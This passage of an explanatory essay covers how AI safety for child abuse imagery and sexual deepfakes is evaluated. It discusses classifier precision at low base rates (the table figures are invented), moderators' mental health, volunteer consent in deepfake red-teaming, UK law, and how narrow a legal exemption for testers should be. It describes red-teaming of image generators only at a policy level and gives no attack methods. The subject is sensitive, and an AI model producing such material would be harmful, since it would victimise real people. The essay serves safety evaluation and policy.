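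In the online evaluation, OpenAI used images that people had uploaded to its services. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool but find about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). With 52 images flagged for every 100 before, each flagged image is about 1.9 times as likely to show abuse. This matches OpenAI's statement that precision, the share of flagged images that really show abuse, roughly doubled.

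The online comparison doesn't measure recall, because finding every missed image would mean checking an enormous number of unflagged uploads. The offline test is still needed to measure it, even though its images may differ from what people upload.

### Why precision depends on rarity

Precision measured offline can be far higher than precision in use. Let *r* be the classifier's recall, *f* the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, and *π* the share of all images that show abuse. Then

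precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Suppose a classifier finds 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. The table shows what happens when it screens 10 million images. All the figures are invented.

| Share of images showing abuse | Abuse images found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,250,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,500 | 9,990 | 46% |
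| 1 in 10,000 | 850 | 9,999 | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. On a test set where half the images show abuse, its flags would almost always be right, but on a service where one image in 100,000 shows abuse, more than 99% of them would be wrong. Automatically reporting every flagged user would then accuse thousands of innocent people. Raising the score needed for a flag would reduce false alarms, but the classifier would also miss more abuse.

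Three companies that tried OpenAI's classifier early reported different measures, so their results don't show that it works better at one company than at another. At fal, which hosts AI image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is the precision for those flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends on the company's rules for banning users. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

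The card calls for shared, independent benchmarking. An authorised body could run different companies' classifiers on the same secure collection without the images leaving it. The generators would still be untested, because having a classifier that can score their pictures automatically doesn't make it lawful to produce them. Without authorised testing, a developer has to learn from what users do after release, as researchers did with Grok's images.

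### The people who look

Human annotation has limits even when the material is legal to hold, because looking at it can harm the raters. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A settlement doesn't establish cause, but there is also survey evidence of a link. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Spence and colleagues found that moderators who more often saw distressing content reported more psychological distress. Such surveys may underestimate the harm, since the people worst affected may already have left the job.

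Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan at Google tested greyscale and blurring as protections for reviewers in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019). Greyscale reduced the material's emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred material difficult to work with. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease let people reveal parts of a blurred picture as needed, and found that this could reduce the emotional impact without making moderation slower or less accurate.

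Those results may not hold for every harm in a safety test. Greyscale could hide the difference between blood and spilled water, and blurring could hide a small hostile symbol. Muting a video removes the soundtrack that may make it harmful. To find out how much a protection affects the ratings, the evaluator can have one group label a small random sample of items with the protection and another group label the same items without it.

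Limiting raters' daily exposure shouldn't make a single rating less accurate, because the material is unchanged, and it may reduce mistakes caused by fatigue. But it spreads the same total amount of viewing across more people. Raters still need support and the option to stop without losing pay.

Automated triage can reduce the amount of harmful media people have to watch. If a classifier flags 5,000 clips and the evaluator only wants to estimate a violation rate, people can watch 200 chosen at random and leave the other 4,800 unwatched. If 150 of the 200 are violations, the classifier's estimated precision is 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. As with any model judge, people also have to check a sample of the clips the classifier didn't flag. A company deciding whether to ban or report individual users can't rely on a sample, because each user needs a separate decision.

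A US bill, the STOP CSAM Act, would make platforms state whether the material they report is AI-generated, a judgment that requires closer viewing than some others. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* objects that this requirement overlooks the toll on the people who have to make that judgment.

### Real faces and voices

In a letter published by the US senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI wrote that it has dedicated red teamers who test whether its video generator Sora can create sexual deepfakes of adults. Evaluators who run such tests must decide whose face to use. Using a stranger's photograph could violate that person even if nobody outside the laboratory sees the result, so evaluators should use adult volunteers.

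Agreeing to be photographed doesn't mean agreeing to a sexualised version of the photograph, so volunteers need to know what kinds of edits the testers will attempt, who will see the results, how long the testers will keep them, and whether the pictures will pass through another company's servers. If a volunteer withdraws, the testers have to be able to find and delete every picture of them. In a voice test, they also have to delete the cloned voice, because it could still be used to make new recordings after the old ones are gone.

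Testing with volunteers' faces measures how well a generator protects private individuals, which may be the more important case, but it reveals little about public figures. A generator may block a request involving a famous politician but comply with the same request for someone it doesn't recognise. For public figures, evaluators can test the request filter alone and stop before the generator makes a picture. Invented faces avoid the problem of consent, but tests that use them can't show whether the system preserves a real person's likeness.

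British law gives developers a further reason to run such tests. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of people, with a maximum sentence of three years. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without the consent of the people shown. Test results would be useful evidence of those steps, provided the tests were lawful.

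### How wide an exemption should be

The main argument for protecting testers is that offenders already probe these systems. If developers can't do the same, offenders may be the first to learn that a safeguard has failed. Substitutes can't fully replace this testing, because only a test of the complete system shows whether the generator and its filters together stop the material.

An exemption is dangerous because it permits people to create and hold material that the law exists to suppress. Someone with a sexual interest in children might apply to do the testing. The images, or a record of the requests that produced them, could leak. A company might also advertise its authorisation as proof of safety without publishing any results.

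The number of illegal images a test creates depends on when the testers stop. If a system fails 5% of the time, 1,000 trials will produce about 50 illegal images. One failure may be enough to decide against release, so the testers can stop as soon as a classifier detects one. If the classifier's recall (the share of failures it detects) is *r*, the test will create about 1/*r* illegal images on average, however often the system fails. That is 1.2 images with a recall of 85% and 1.6 with a recall of 61.3%. Stopping early gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, but the developer doesn't need a precise one to know that the system isn't ready.

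This makes a strong case for a narrow exemption. The law could protect named people who work on isolated computers, score outputs automatically, delete them promptly and keep a log that an outside inspector checks. It could also require testers to publish how many trials they ran and whether any failed. A general defence for anyone who claims to be doing research would be much harder to police, and it would be harder to tell whether someone possessing the material was an offender or a tester.

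Independent researchers may find it hard to qualify for a narrow exemption, and developers would then do much of the testing of their own systems. Charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation could provide an outside check if they get access to unreleased models and enough money to test them.

Even a well-run scheme would cover only part of the problem. The British government's factsheet describes offenders who further train ordinary AI models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. A developer's test of the original model doesn't show what it could produce after such training, and testing that directly would mean training a model on abuse images. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further than its testing plan.
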